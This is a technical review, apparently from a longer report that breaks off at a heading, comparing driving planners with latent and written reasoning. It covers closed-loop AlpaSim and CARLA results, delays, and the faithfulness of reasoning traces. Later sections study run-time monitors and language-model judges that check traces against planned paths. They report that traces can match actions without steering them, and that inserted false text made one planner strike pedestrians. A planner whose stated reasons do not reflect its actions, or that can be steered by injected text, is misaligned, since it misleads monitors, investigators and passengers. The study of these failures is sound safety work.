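The AlpaSim score measures how many kilometres a car drives between events such as close encounters and departures from the road. One version counts only events that are the planner's fault, which excludes rear-end encounters (*Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report*, 2026). *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) advises weighing the score against progress and the individual safety events.

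NVIDIA's results for Alpamayo 2 Super illustrate that a small open-loop error is a poor guide to how often a car collides or nearly collides. On 1,434 difficult recorded samples, the best of the model's six paths was on average 0.911 m from the human driver's. In closed-loop simulation with AlpaSim, it scored 1.50 ± 0.13 on 913 reconstructed scenes, and the simulation revealed collisions and close encounters that the open-loop scores had missed.

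In the 2026 AlpaSim challenge, a scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays from the recorded driving corridor. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), which describes one team's entry, found that the team lost the most points to collisions, mainly with slower or stationary vehicles ahead when the planned path didn't include braking. The team added a separate detector that brakes when the planner doesn't. The braking failures resemble the shortcut of continuing at the same speed, which can have little effect on an open-loop average.

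### A small planner with no reasoning steps

KE:SAI's planner scored ahead of Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim in November 2026. It has 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Alpamayo 1.5, and it generates no text and has no latent rollout. Its inputs are the car's speed, two images taken a second apart by one front camera and, optionally, a few points along the intended route.

KE:SAI also trained on far less driving data than Alpamayo 1, about 1,800 hours of public recordings compared with 80,000 hours of selected ones. About seven of those 1,800 hours were AlpaSim training scenes, which may have helped the planner handle the simulator's images. But KE:SAI had no closed-loop training, and the same weights did well on five other benchmarks.

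The result shows that a planner can reach this level in AlpaSim without reasoning steps of either kind. KE:SAI credits its training method, which stops the planner from relying on shortcuts. If that is right, planners may seem to need reasoning partly because of problems in how they learn from recordings.

The small planner's reported lead does not show that reasoning steps are useless, because they might improve that planner too. The lead also does not extend to Alpamayo 2 Super. *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (2026) found that models that answer questions about traffic more accurately generally drive more safely in AlpaSim. Alpamayo-R1 was an exception. It drove better than its answers would suggest because its training concentrated on paths. A fair test of reasoning would change only the reasoning steps and keep the planner and its training the same.

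### Latent planners in closed-loop tests

LCDrive, LaST-VLA, OneVL and DriveFuture have no reported closed-loop results. LCDrive's tests compare its paths with recordings, and the driving scores of the other three come mainly from NAVSIM. Claims that these planners drive well therefore rest on tests that fix in advance what the planner will see.

FutureX reports closed-loop results on 12 CARLA routes in two simulated towns. Adding its world model to TransFuser raised the driving score from 73.3 to 84.3 in one town and from 35.1 to 53.7 in the other. In the second town, average route completion rose from 69.4% to 87.1%. Collisions with vehicles fell from 1.38 to 0.07 per kilometre, but the combined measure of violations stayed at 0.63, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop. The improvement in route completion is easier to trust. Because the comparison is with TransFuser alone,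 it doesn't separate the effect of running the world model from the effect of training with it.

*Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) tests LaPla, which it describes as a latent-aligned planner, on 60 AlpaSim scenarios of about 20 seconds each. Before the test, the developers fine-tuned it on 20,000 frames collected for the purpose. With only 60 scenarios, one extra failure lowers the success rate by 1.7 percentage points.

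*DriveFoundry* reports the largest closed-loop test of a latent planner in this report. The planner, Xiaomi-Drive-o1, proposes paths and rates them. It can also run latent steps for perception, causes and the future scene, passing the resulting vectors from one task to the next. Xiaomi ran it on 1,607 AlpaSim scenes, along with two NVIDIA planners that reason in text.

| Planner | Parameters | At-fault close encounters | Leaves the road | Progress | AlpaSim score, at-fault events |
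|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 9.8 billion | 5.9% | 19.9% | 59.0% | 0.50 km |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 5.7% | 10.3% | 64.3% | 0.75 km |
| Xiaomi-Drive-o1, small | 0.8 billion | 6.1% | 12.7% | 58.0% | 0.49 km |
| Xiaomi-Drive-o1, large | 9 billion | 5.4% | 9.8% | 62.6% | 0.68 km |

The large Xiaomi planner had the lowest rates of close encounters and road departures, but its lead over Alpamayo 2 Super in at-fault encounters is about five scenes. Alpamayo 2 Super made more progress and drove further between events, at 0.75 km. That is half the 1.50 km in NVIDIA's own test, which used a different set of scenes, so AlpaSim scores from different papers are not comparable.

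Xiaomi also tested the small model with its extra latent steps on and off, which comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. With the weights unchanged, running all the steps reduced close encounters of every kind from 30.8% to 23.5% and road departures from 19.7% to 12.5%. The AlpaSim score for all events rose from 0.18 to 0.30 km. Letting the model decide when to run the extra steps gave nearly the same results with 28% of the tokens. The steps include perception and causes as well as a forecast, so the gain may not come from the forecast.

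Joint training on these tasks reduced close encounters from 43.6% to 30.8% even with the extra steps turned off. Turning the steps on afterwards produced a smaller drop. FutureX showed a similar pattern on NAVSIM, where most of the gain came from adding the latent loss during training. In Xiaomi's closed-loop test, though, running the steps during driving still made a substantial difference.

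## Do latent steps drive better than written ones, and at what delay?

Xiaomi's closed-loop test compared a planner with its latent steps on and off. It shows that latent steps can help, but not whether written steps would have helped as much. LCDrive, OneVL and LaST-VLA compared latent steps with written ones, and each reported a better overall score for the latent planner, but the planners also differed in their data, labels or training. Latent steps are not always faster, and LCDrive's published delay appears to have been measured with a shorter chain of reasoning than its published accuracy.

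### LCDrive against a text planner

Tan and colleagues compared LCDrive with a text planner of the same architecture, using weights from NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* team. No planner in this table received oracle information, and lower values are better in every column.

| Planner | ADE (m) | Leaves the road within 2.5 s | Leaves the road within 5 s | Collides within 2.5 s | Collides within 5 s | Corner distance (m) |
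|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 1.762 | 1.75% | 5.28% | 0.35% | 2.21% | 0.986 |
| Text | 1.650 | 1.39% | 3.01% | 0.28% | 0.91% | 0.642 |
| Latent, before reinforcement learning | 1.668 | 1.27% | 3.54% | 0.32% | 1.59% | 0.904 |
| Latent, after reinforcement learning | 1.626 | 1.22% | 3.29% | 0.29% | 0.84% | 0.880 |

Latent and written reasoning both give better driving results than no reasoning. The finished LCDrive, which reasons in latent steps, is ahead of the text planner on three measures and behind on the other three. Its ADE is lower by 2.4 cm, or 1.5%. It has a collision within five seconds in about 16 fewer clips out of 23,758, a difference that chance could easily produce. The text planner's 27% lead in corner distance is much larger, although that measure may use the best of six samples instead of the average.

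LCDrive's reinforcement learning rewarded a low ADE, while the text planner in this comparison had no reinforcement learning. Before that stage, the text planner did better than LCDrive on five of the six measures, including ADE. Reinforcement learning reduced the ADE of *Alpamayo-R1*, another text planner, by 0.20 m on other data, and a much smaller reduction would close the ADE gap between the text planner and LCDrive here.

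### Which scenes the lead comes from

In Tan and colleagues' results, the text planner has a lower ADE than LCDrive in nine of the fifteen scenario categories, although they write that LCDrive has the lower ADE in every scenario. The paper cites two of these nine as examples of LCDrive's largest leads: following the vehicle ahead (1.708 m for LCDrive, 1.455 m for text) and stopping for a vehicle (0.942 m and 0.919 m).

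The six categories with the widest gaps, in either direction, are these:

| Scenario | No reasoning (m) | Text (m) | LCDrive (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General driving | 1.268 | 1.434 | 1.166 |
| Speed control | 1.573 | 2.037 | 1.376 |
| Steering around a static obstacle | 1.575 | 1.855 | 1.387 |
| Following the vehicle ahead | 1.861 | 1.455 | 1.708 |
| Lane change | 2.579 | 2.167 | 2.423 |
| Cut-in | 2.583 | 1.884 | 2.385 |

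Averaged over the 14 specific scenarios, the two planners are level, at 1.776 m for text and 1.779 m for LCDrive. The overall lead therefore comes mainly from general driving, which makes up 30% of the clips. (With the stated mix of clips, the category figures would give overall errors of 1.673 m and 1.595 m, not the published 1.650 m and 1.626 m, so the real mix or the averaging must differ somewhat from the description.)

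LCDrive's lead over the text planner is widest in the first three rows. The planner with no reasoning also beats the text planner in those rows, which latent reasoning cannot explain. LCDrive and the planner with no reasoning both trained on clips selected in the same way as the test clips. The text planner trained mostly on other driving, which may have put it at a disadvantage in ordinary scenes. LCDrive's lead over the planner with no reasoning is more consistent, with a lower ADE in all fifteen categories.

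### Unequal data and unequal labels

The text planner trained first on more than 100 times as much driving as LCDrive's 87-hour training set, then on clips paired with written reasoning, about ten times as many clips as LCDrive had. Tan and colleagues argue that this should favour the text planner, which would make LCDrive's result more impressive. This is reasonable if LCDrive learned only from the 87 hours, but not if it started from an *Alpamayo-R1* checkpoint, as the conference appendix describes.

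LCDrive also learned from labelled boxes around nearby road users, which the planner with no reasoning did not. Learning to predict those boxes could improve a planner's image features even if it never rolled out a future, as the extra loss in FutureX seems to have done.

To separate the two effects, the researchers would need a planner that learns to predict the current traffic from the same boxes but outputs a path without rollouts. They tested a planner without rollouts that receives a summary of the traffic, but only with true agent states. The improvement from 1.762 m to 1.668 m before reinforcement learning therefore combines the value of the labels with that of the rollouts. The researchers also report no reinforcement learning for the deployable planner without reasoning, so reinforcement learning might have produced part of the further drop to 1.626 m without any latent steps.

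### The timed version had 42 tokens

The conference appendix by Tan and colleagues gives delays on an RTX A5000, a workstation graphics card, for one clip at a time.

| Planner | Reasoning tokens | Reasoning time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0 | 0 ms | 1,433 ms |
| LCDrive-Light | 24 | 755 ms | 2,190 ms |
| LCDrive | 42 | 1,388 ms | 2,814 ms |
| Text | 72 | 2,447 ms | 3,873 ms |

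All three reasoning planners produce about 30 tokens a second. A latent token therefore takes about as long as a text token, and LCDrive is faster here only because it uses fewer tokens.

The accuracy results probably come from a longer version. Tan and colleagues say they used five steps and two branches, which take 120 tokens, in all experiments unless otherwise specified. Two other details support this for the oracle planner. Its ADE of 1.268 m in the main results matches the 120-token point in the test of different depths, and the analysis of its proposals uses two branches of 50 movements each. For the deployable planner, the stated default is the only evidence, but nothing in the paper suggests a different setting.

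At the measured rate, 120 tokens would take about four seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for the text planner's reasoning. It is also unclear which setting the researchers timed. Each step in each branch takes 12 tokens, and 42 is not a multiple of 12. Three steps in a single branch would take 36 tokens, leaving six for markers, but LCDrive-Light's 24 tokens fit one step in each of two branches with no markers. The researchers report no deployable ADE for either timed version, so LCDrive's accuracy and delay figures come from different settings.

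The four-second estimate assumes that every token takes the same time. At 30 tokens a second, the 64 tokens of the final path would take more than two seconds, but the timing table lists only 372 ms for this stage. The timed planner must have produced its path by a faster method. If the proposals could use that method too, their 120 tokens might take much less than four seconds.

LCDrive has the advantage of a predictable delay, because it uses a fixed number of tokens. The longest written trace, at 252 tokens, would take more than eight seconds on this hardware.

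All of these delays would be too long for a car. Tan and colleagues note that LCDrive could use the software and hardware optimisations that brought *Alpamayo-R1* down to 99 ms. At *Alpamayo-R1*'s token generation speed, reasoning would take about 74 ms with 42 latent tokens, 210 ms with 120, and 126 ms with an average written trace. Only the 42-token version would come close to the 100 ms limit once the rest of the computation is included.

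Text reasoning can also become faster without becoming shorter. In *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*, Dinh and Khan (2026) noticed that most words in a driving trace can be predicted from the car's recent motion, and only a few depend on new information in the images. They used a fast component for the predictable words and the full model for the rest, which made the reasoning step about four times faster than in the original Alpamayo planner. The same speedup would cut the text planner's 2,447 ms to about 610 ms, less than even LCDrive-Light needs.

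The approach builds on speculative decoding, in which a large model checks several guessed tokens at once. LCDrive's movement codes might allow this, because a guessed code can be checked for an exact match. But its world-model tokens are vectors, so developers would have to decide how close a guess must be to count as a match.

### OneVL against its own baselines

*Xiaomi OneVL* (2026) makes a more even comparison, because all the planners trained for the paper start from the same 4-billion-parameter model and none is trained with reinforcement learning. It tests them on NAVSIM and three other datasets: ROADWork, which covers construction zones, with errors measured in image pixels; Impromptu, a collection of unusual scenes such as roads with unclear edges; and recordings from *Alpamayo-R1*.

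| Planner | NAVSIM (PDMS) | ROADWork (ADE, pixels) | Impromptu (ADE, m) | *Alpamayo-R1* data (ADE, m) | Delay on NAVSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 87.47 | 15.98 | 1.46 | 3.27 | 4.49 s |
| Text | 88.29 | 13.18 | 1.42 | 2.99 | 6.58 s |
| Three older latent methods | 83.92 to 84.84 | 15.44 to 16.49 | 1.49 to 2.43 | 3.22 to 3.40 | 5.93 to 10.86 s |
| OneVL | 88.84 | 12.49 | 1.34 | 2.62 | 4.46 s |

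OneVL beats written steps on NAVSIM by 0.55 points, half the 1.1-point spread between TransFuser runs that differed only in random seed. But its error is also 5% to 12% lower on the other three datasets, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The older latent methods (Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT) do worse than written steps on all four datasets. Replacing sentences with vectors is therefore not enough to improve a planner, and the result depends on how developers train the vectors.

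Training favoured OneVL. The text planner made two passes through the training data, while OneVL's main model made seven, two in its first stage and five in its last. Extra passes do not guarantee a better planner, since the older latent methods had six and still did poorly. But the developers report no text planner trained for seven passes.

OneVL learned from future camera frames as well as written rationales, while the text planner had only the rationales. Without the visual decoder, through which it learns from the frames, OneVL scored 87.97 on NAVSIM, slightly below the text planner's 88.29. Lu and colleagues suggest that OneVL beats text partly because a few latent tokens filter out irrelevant detail. This result gives that idea little support, because OneVL lost its lead without the visual decoder even though its tokens were just as compact. The future frames seem to matter more, and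 a text planner might benefit from them too.

OneVL takes about as long as the planner with no reasoning because it processes all its latent tokens in one pass. The older methods compute theirs one after another. On NAVSIM, *CODI* took 8.62 seconds and *SIM-CoT* took 10.86, both longer than the text planner. The delay from text reasoning depends on how long the text is. It added 2.1 seconds on NAVSIM and 6.0 on ROADWork, but less than half a second on the *Alpamayo-R1* data, where a trace may be a single sentence about a green light.

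OneVL in this form takes 4.46 seconds to output a path. A car at 50 km/h travels 62 metres in that time, so this version is too slow to drive a car. Most of the delay comes from writing out the waypoints one token at a time. A faster variant avoids this by using a small network that reads the last latent token and outputs the whole path at once. It takes 0.24 seconds, or 3.3 metres of travel, and scores 86.83.

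That score is lower than the 87.47 of the slow planner with no reasoning. We can't tell whether the latent steps help the fast variant, because the developers did not test the same quick output without them. Still, latent reasoning could save the most time when the path output is quick, because a text planner with that output would still need about two seconds on NAVSIM to generate its reasoning, which would be most of its delay.

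### LaST-VLA and its two scores

Luo and colleagues found the largest advantage for latent steps. In their ablation, after reinforcement learning, the planner scored 86.0 PDMS on NAVSIM with no reasoning, 87.2 when reasoning in text, 89.8 with latent steps but no teacher models, and 91.3 with both. The score of the latent version without teachers was unstable, but it beat text by 2.6 points, so the teachers' extra information is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

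Compared with no reasoning, text reasoning improved only the progress subscore, from 79.6 to 83.0, while the subscores for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision fell slightly. Latent steps with teachers also improved progress, and raised the subscore for staying on the road from 94.3 to 97.9. This fits the idea that vectors preserve geometry better than sentences do. In separate tests, the latent planner also answered questions about objects' positions more accurately than a text-reasoning version of its base model, averaging 84.3% against 76.6%.

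The text version may be a weak baseline, though. AdaThinkDrive, another text planner built on the same 8-billion-parameter model, scores 90.3, which cuts LaST-VLA's lead from 4.1 points to 1.0. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reports 90.3 for Curious-VLA, a text planner with only 3 billion parameters.

Much of that score came from how Chen and colleagues chose scenes for reinforcement learning. With GRPO, a planner learns almost nothing from a scene when all the sampled paths earn the same reward. When they chose scenes by their difficulty for human drivers, training collapsed and the planner scored 35.2. When they chose scenes where the planner's own attempts varied in quality, it scored 90.1. Adding written reasoning before reinforcement learning raised the score by only 1.7 points, from 83.9 to 85.6. The result of comparing text and latent planners can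 therefore depend more on how well each team runs its reinforcement learning than on the form of the reasoning.

Reinforcement learning also explains why LaST-VLA has two published scores. Its own paper reports 91.3, measured after reinforcement learning. *Xiaomi OneVL* lists the score before that stage, 87.30, to match OneVL, which had no reinforcement learning. At the same stage of training, OneVL is ahead by 1.54 points with half as many parameters, but the finished LaST-VLA is ahead of OneVL by about 2.5 points.

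Luo and colleagues do not report delays for their text and latent versions. LaST-VLA generates its 48 latent steps one after another, so it cannot save time the way OneVL does.

### What a fair comparison would need

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, argues that developers should judge a planner's reasoning by whether it leads to safer plans that follow the route better, not by how plausible its explanations are. To find out whether text or latent steps do this better, a builder would need to keep everything else the same:

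- **Data:** Start both planners from the same checkpoint and train them on the same clips for the same number of passes.
- **Supervision:** If the latent planner learns from agent boxes, future frames or teacher models, give the text planner the same extra training task. Add a third planner that has the task but no reasoning steps, to measure what the labels contribute by themselves.
- **Reinforcement learning:** Use the same reward and the same amount of training, put equal effort into choosing scenes for each planner, and report scores from before and after this stage.
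- **Token budget:** Give both planners the same number of reasoning tokens, and measure accuracy and delay on the same version. Because some planners process many tokens in one pass, compare them at equal delay as well, using the fastest decoding method available for each.
- **Random seeds:** Train each planner several times. If OneVL and its text baseline vary as much between runs as TransFuser does, it would take about eight runs of each for their 0.55-point gap to reach twice its standard error.

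## What is lost when the reasoning cannot be read

The choice between written and latent steps involves more than accuracy and delay. Engineers read written steps to find faults, run-time monitors check them before the car follows a plan, investigators search them after a crash, and passengers might see them on a screen. A planner with latent steps provides only vectors for all of these uses.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) includes a reasoning trace that gives a vehicle directly ahead as the reason for keeping distance, although that vehicle was in the next lane. An engineer who reads the trace knows to check how the planner assigns vehicles to lanes. If LCDrive braked on a clear road, the engineer could store the world-model tokens and replay the clip, but would have to alter the input piece by piece to find the cause.

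A run-time monitor is separate software that checks each plan as the car drives. Without text, it can still reject a path that runs into another car, but it can't detect that the planner's reasoning concluded the car should yield and its plan then had the car accelerate. After a crash, an investigator may want to know whether the planner had detected a particular car before the impact. A stored sentence might answer that, but reading stored vectors requires the same version of the model and a decoder that may recover only part of their content. To explain the car's actions to a passenger, a developer would have to add a second model that writes captions and plays no part in the driving.

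The investigator and the passenger need the trace to be faithful, since a plausible but false reason would mislead them. The monitor needs only a clear statement of intent that it can compare with the path. The engineer can treat a trace as a clue and test it.

### What official rules require

Regulators mostly require records of what the car did. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a log of events such as activation, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions, each with a time stamp and some with a coded reason. China's mandatory standard GB 44497-2024, which took effect in January 2026, requires automated cars to record data about the vehicle's motion, the state of the driving system and the surroundings. In the United States, a standing order from the road safety agency NHTSA, last amended in June 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes,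 including a written account by the company's staff.

None of these three rules requires the planner to output its reasoning as text, so a planner with latent steps can comply as easily as one that writes its steps out. Investigators who want to know why the car chose its path must rely on whatever else the developer stores.

### Changing the words while the scene stays the same

How much these readers lose depends on whether written traces are faithful. Researchers can test this by replacing the trace with text that has a different meaning and recomputing the path from the same images and past motion. If the path does not change, the text did not determine it.

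Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this for four planners on 799 scenes from DriveLM, a set of language annotations for nuScenes, and 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV. They deleted the trace, replaced it with filler, inserted a decision from another scene, or changed the decision itself, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Because any rewording might shift a path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

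effect = distance(path with edited text, original path) − distance(path with paraphrase, original path)

The distance is the ADE between two paths from the same planner, so it measures how far the path moved and not whether it got worse.

| Planner and data | Trace deleted (m) | Decision from another scene (m) | Wrong decision (m) | Cameras blanked (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
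| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION respond more to whether text is present than to its meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 does respond to meaning, but even putting the wrong decision in its text moved its path only 19.46% as far as blanking the cameras did. Manalu and colleagues therefore describe the link between text and path as weak. However, blanking the cameras is a severe comparison, and the wrong decision still moved the last waypoint by 2.09 m, which is more than half a lane if the shift was sideways.

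Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace changed the planned path barely more than paraphrasing it did. This suggests that the planner can usually produce the same path without the text, but that a wrong sentence can still change that path.

The researchers also tested whether the trace changes when the scene does. They erased an object that the trace had named, such as a stopped truck, from every camera frame and ran the planner again. The new traces stopped citing the missing object, which is some evidence that engineers can use them to see what the planner has registered. But the path did not always match the manoeuvre in the new trace. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's trace changed from nudging right to nudging left while its path stayed almost the same.

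### Text that agrees with the path without steering it

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests in the CARLA simulator, where they could also let the edited text affect a whole drive. They first put each planner's own text back through the editing procedure. The path did not change at all, so the procedure itself did not cause the effects.

They then took a trace that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty street. The trace shortened ORION's planned distance over the next three seconds in 81.9% of steps, by 0.437 m on average. The same words in random order had nearly the same effect, at 81.4% of steps and 0.429 m. Repeating the word "depicts" had a larger effect, at 90.4% and 0.846 m. An instruction to accelerate also made ORION brake, so the words affect its path, but not through their meaning.

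Comparing only ORION's text with its driving would not have revealed this. The text's stated plan to speed up, slow down or hold speed matched the driving in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and distance. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the text and the path both depend on the same images, so the two can agree without one causing the other.

Alpamayo 1.5 often scored lower for agreement, partly because it braked early and its text still included instructions to slow down when the car was already crawling. Yet its text influenced its driving much more. When the researchers inserted a trace about a car ahead while the road was empty, the planner covered 20.1 m less than usual in 5.9 seconds. With a trace about a pedestrian, it covered 14.9 m less.

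That influence can be dangerous. When a real obstacle was ahead, the researchers inserted text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Alpamayo 1.5 then hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the centre in three of four, but it always stopped for a car that filled the lane. Without the inserted text, it stopped every time. If a planner follows its text, the text is a more faithful account of how it drives, but errors in the text also affect the driving. CARLA's images differ from the real recordings on which NVIDIA trained the planner, which probably made it rely more on words, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the effect sizes as upper limits.

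*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found no such influence in the same planner. In one scene, where the car accelerates straight through a green light, the researchers replaced the trace with five contradictory ones: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, accelerate, turn left, and turn right. Alpamayo 1.5's path did not visibly change, even when they removed the images and the past motion. The traces had no effect on OpenREAD, another driving planner, when it had images. They had some effect on its path when it had only past motion, and a clear effect when it had neither.

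This result is hard to reconcile with the other two studies, but it carries less weight because it comes from a single scene and the researchers judged the paths by eye. For Alpamayo 1.5, the text had no effect under any condition, so the experiment can't show whether the planner ignores text or the replacement text never reached the part that produces the path. After each replacement, Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the stored values that this part reads, and they saw large effects.

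The main benchmark in *CausalDriveBench* is much larger, with 7,285 questions about what causes the car's behaviour. Across 13 models, the share of correct answers had almost no correlation with path error. UniDrive-VLA had the lowest path error, 0.68 m, but answered only 54.9% of questions correctly. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, answered 70.6% correctly and had an error of 1.79 m. The earlier finding that models with better answers drive more safely came from closed-loop tests, whereas path error measures distance from a recorded path. Still, an engineer shouldn't treat a model's sensible answer about a scene as evidence that it planned the path well.

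### Why a wrong trace ruined navigation at Li Auto

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, found a far stronger effect with a planner at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. One of the planner's tasks is to choose a turn in an underground car park, for example to reach the exit. In every scene, the researchers gave it the same trace about a right-turn exit sign, which ended with the decision to turn right. Its F1 score, which penalizes both wrong and missed answers, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

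The trace in this task gives the answer just before the planner has to, so a planner that copied the last direction it read would fail in this way. To rule out copying, Lin and colleagues kept each scene's own trace and reversed only the direction words in its decision, and F1 fell to 16.80%. In their example, the altered trace still mentions a left-turn sign but ends with a decision to turn right. This shows that the planner follows the stated decision over the evidence earlier in the trace, but copying would produce the same result.

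The same kind of planner also produced paths in a second task, such as parking near a silver SUV. A fixed wrong trace raised its ADE from 1.83 m to only 2.00 m. These figures measure distance from the correct path, so the planned paths moved by at least 0.17 m on average and possibly by more. The researchers also measured the text's contribution directly, by blanking the trace and checking how much less probable the correct output became:

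contribution = log *p*(output | image, instruction, trace) − log *p*(output | image, instruction, blank trace)

The trace contributed 1.81 in the turn task and 0.09 in the path task, while blanking the image gave 0.25 and 0.48. Text therefore mattered more than images for choosing a turn, but less for drawing a path. The other studies measured paths, which explains much of their apparent conflict with these results.

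Other design differences probably contribute. The Li Auto planner is described as taking images and an instruction as input, whereas Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA also receive the car's past motion, which strongly predicts where the car will go next. The planners also connect text to action differently. Li Auto's planner writes its turn as the next few tokens after the trace, ORION condenses its text into one vector for a separate path generator, and Alpamayo 1.5's path generator uses image features alongside the text. AutoVLA also puts text and action in one sequence but responds only weakly to changes in meaning, so that design alone is not enough to make the text matter.

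Training also matters. Nguyen and colleagues found the text's effect three to five times weaker in the released Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo 1.5. The released Alpamayo-R1 had no reinforcement learning, while Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with a reward for agreement between text and path. Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger base model and more training data, so the reward may not explain all of the difference.

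### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

Lin and colleagues propose changing the order, so that the planner outputs its decision first and the explanation second. They call this decide-then-explain. The model's probability for the whole output then splits into two parts:

*p*(decision, explanation) = *p*(decision | image, instruction) × *p*(explanation | decision, image, instruction)

The planner outputs its decision, such as "turn right", before its explanation, so the words of the explanation can't have influenced the choice. Instead, the decision influences the explanation, because it is already in the planner's context when the planner generates the reasons.

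| Li Auto planner | Turn choice (F1) | Path (ADE, m) |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 73.49% | 1.82 |
| Text first | 72.14% | 1.83 |
| Text first, with improved traces | 73.85% | 1.74 |
| Decision first | 74.50% | 1.80 |

Putting the decision first gave the best turn choices. For paths, however, writing the reasons first worked better once the researchers had cut the traces down to the observations that mattered. The quality of the text therefore affected paths more than its position did. (The description of the training data also seems to place the path after the explanation, with only a short statement of intent before it. If so, the text could still influence the path, although the measured contribution was zero.)

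Planners trained on different orders may learn different things, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the order used when the car drives. For a cleaner comparison, Lin and colleagues trained one planner on an equal mix of both orders. With the same weights, it scored 71.71% when it wrote the text first and 74.04% when it decided first. In a robot-arm test, the success rate was also higher for deciding first, at 69.2%, than for text first (67.1%) or a baseline without text (62.0%).

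The planner can also act sooner. A turn takes 3 tokens and an average explanation takes 130, so the decision is available after 3 tokens instead of 133. The developer can skip the explanation or generate it later. But explanations still seem to help during training, because deciding before explaining worked better than using no text. The extra training tasks in FutureX and Xiaomi-Drive-o1 helped in the same way.

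Written reasons helped most when the planner started from a weak base model. Writing them first raised F1 from 63.73% to 68.89% for a model trained only to connect images with language, but lowered it by more than a percentage point for two models given further training on driving.

An explanation written after the decision is weak evidence for an investigator. The planner can still use the image and its own earlier computations, so the explanation may be correct, but training only teaches the planner to produce text that suits the decision. Such an explanation is probably less useful to a run-time monitor too. If the planner wrongly decides to hold its speed behind the silver car, it will probably also write that the lane is clear, and a check that the explanation agrees with the decision would find nothing wrong.

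### Checking the text against the path

A reasoning trace can be useful to a monitor even if it is not fully faithful. If the trace describes yielding but the path accelerates, at least one of them is wrong, whatever caused the path. Yu and colleagues tested this idea on 150 traces and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim.

They first checked whether each trace was reliable, which required it to describe the scene correctly, propose something safe and make sense. Fifty traces failed, 43 of them because they described something the images did not support. Reliable traces made up 61 of the 75 about lane keeping, but only 16 of the 42 about lane changes and 3 of the 8 about yielding. The planner's text is thus least reliable in situations like the cut-in, where a monitor would be most useful.

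Among the 100 reliable traces, 26 did not match the path. Yu and colleagues built three kinds of monitor to find these mismatches. One uses fixed rules to translate both the text and the path into standard manoeuvres. Another gives the text and the waypoints to a judge, usually a language model, which rates how well they match. The third, lane-aware monitor also gives the judge each waypoint's distance from the centre of the lane.

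| Monitor and judge | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 | 0.38 | 0.002 s |
| Waypoints only, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.78 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 | 0.10 s |

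Lane information helps when comparing the text with the path, because a curve in the road can look like a change of direction. In one example, the action given in the text was to nudge left, but the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading. The road bent right, and the car had moved left within its lane, which matched the text.

The same problem may affect a result from Manalu and colleagues, who judged each path's direction by the side on which it ended. By that test, Alpamayo 1.5 followed its stated left or right in only 71 of 155 scenes, compared with 187 of 202 for AutoVLA. Small nudges on bends could account for some of Alpamayo 1.5's apparent contradictions. Yu and colleagues, who had lane geometry available, found 26 mismatches in 100, which suggests a lower rate of contradiction, although they had already removed the unreliable traces.

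Mismatches were also a useful warning of danger. Of the 26 paths that did not match their text, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. The lane-aware monitor flagged all 7 unsafe mismatches with every judge, but it also flagged 18 to 38 of the 91 safe paths.

The researchers compared this with monitors that don't read text, the only kind that could be used with a planner whose steps are unreadable. A check for road users within two seconds' reach flagged 4 of the 9 unsafe paths and gave 33 false alarms. The better of two detectors for unusual camera images flagged 3 and gave 16 false alarms. This is a rough measure of what a monitor loses without text. It probably exaggerates the loss, because the two alternatives were simple and people had already removed every unreliable trace, which no one would be there to do in a moving car.

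Speed is another obstacle. Alpamayo 1.5 makes a new plan every tenth of a second. Jev 1.14, which chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, nearly keeps up but gives many false alarms. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is more accurate but could check only about one plan in 38. Waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of one slower judge's warnings that were correct from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of mismatches it found from 88% to 60%. All these tests used recorded plans, so no one yet knows whether acting on the alarms would prevent crashes.

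### Taking the reasons from the planner that chose the path

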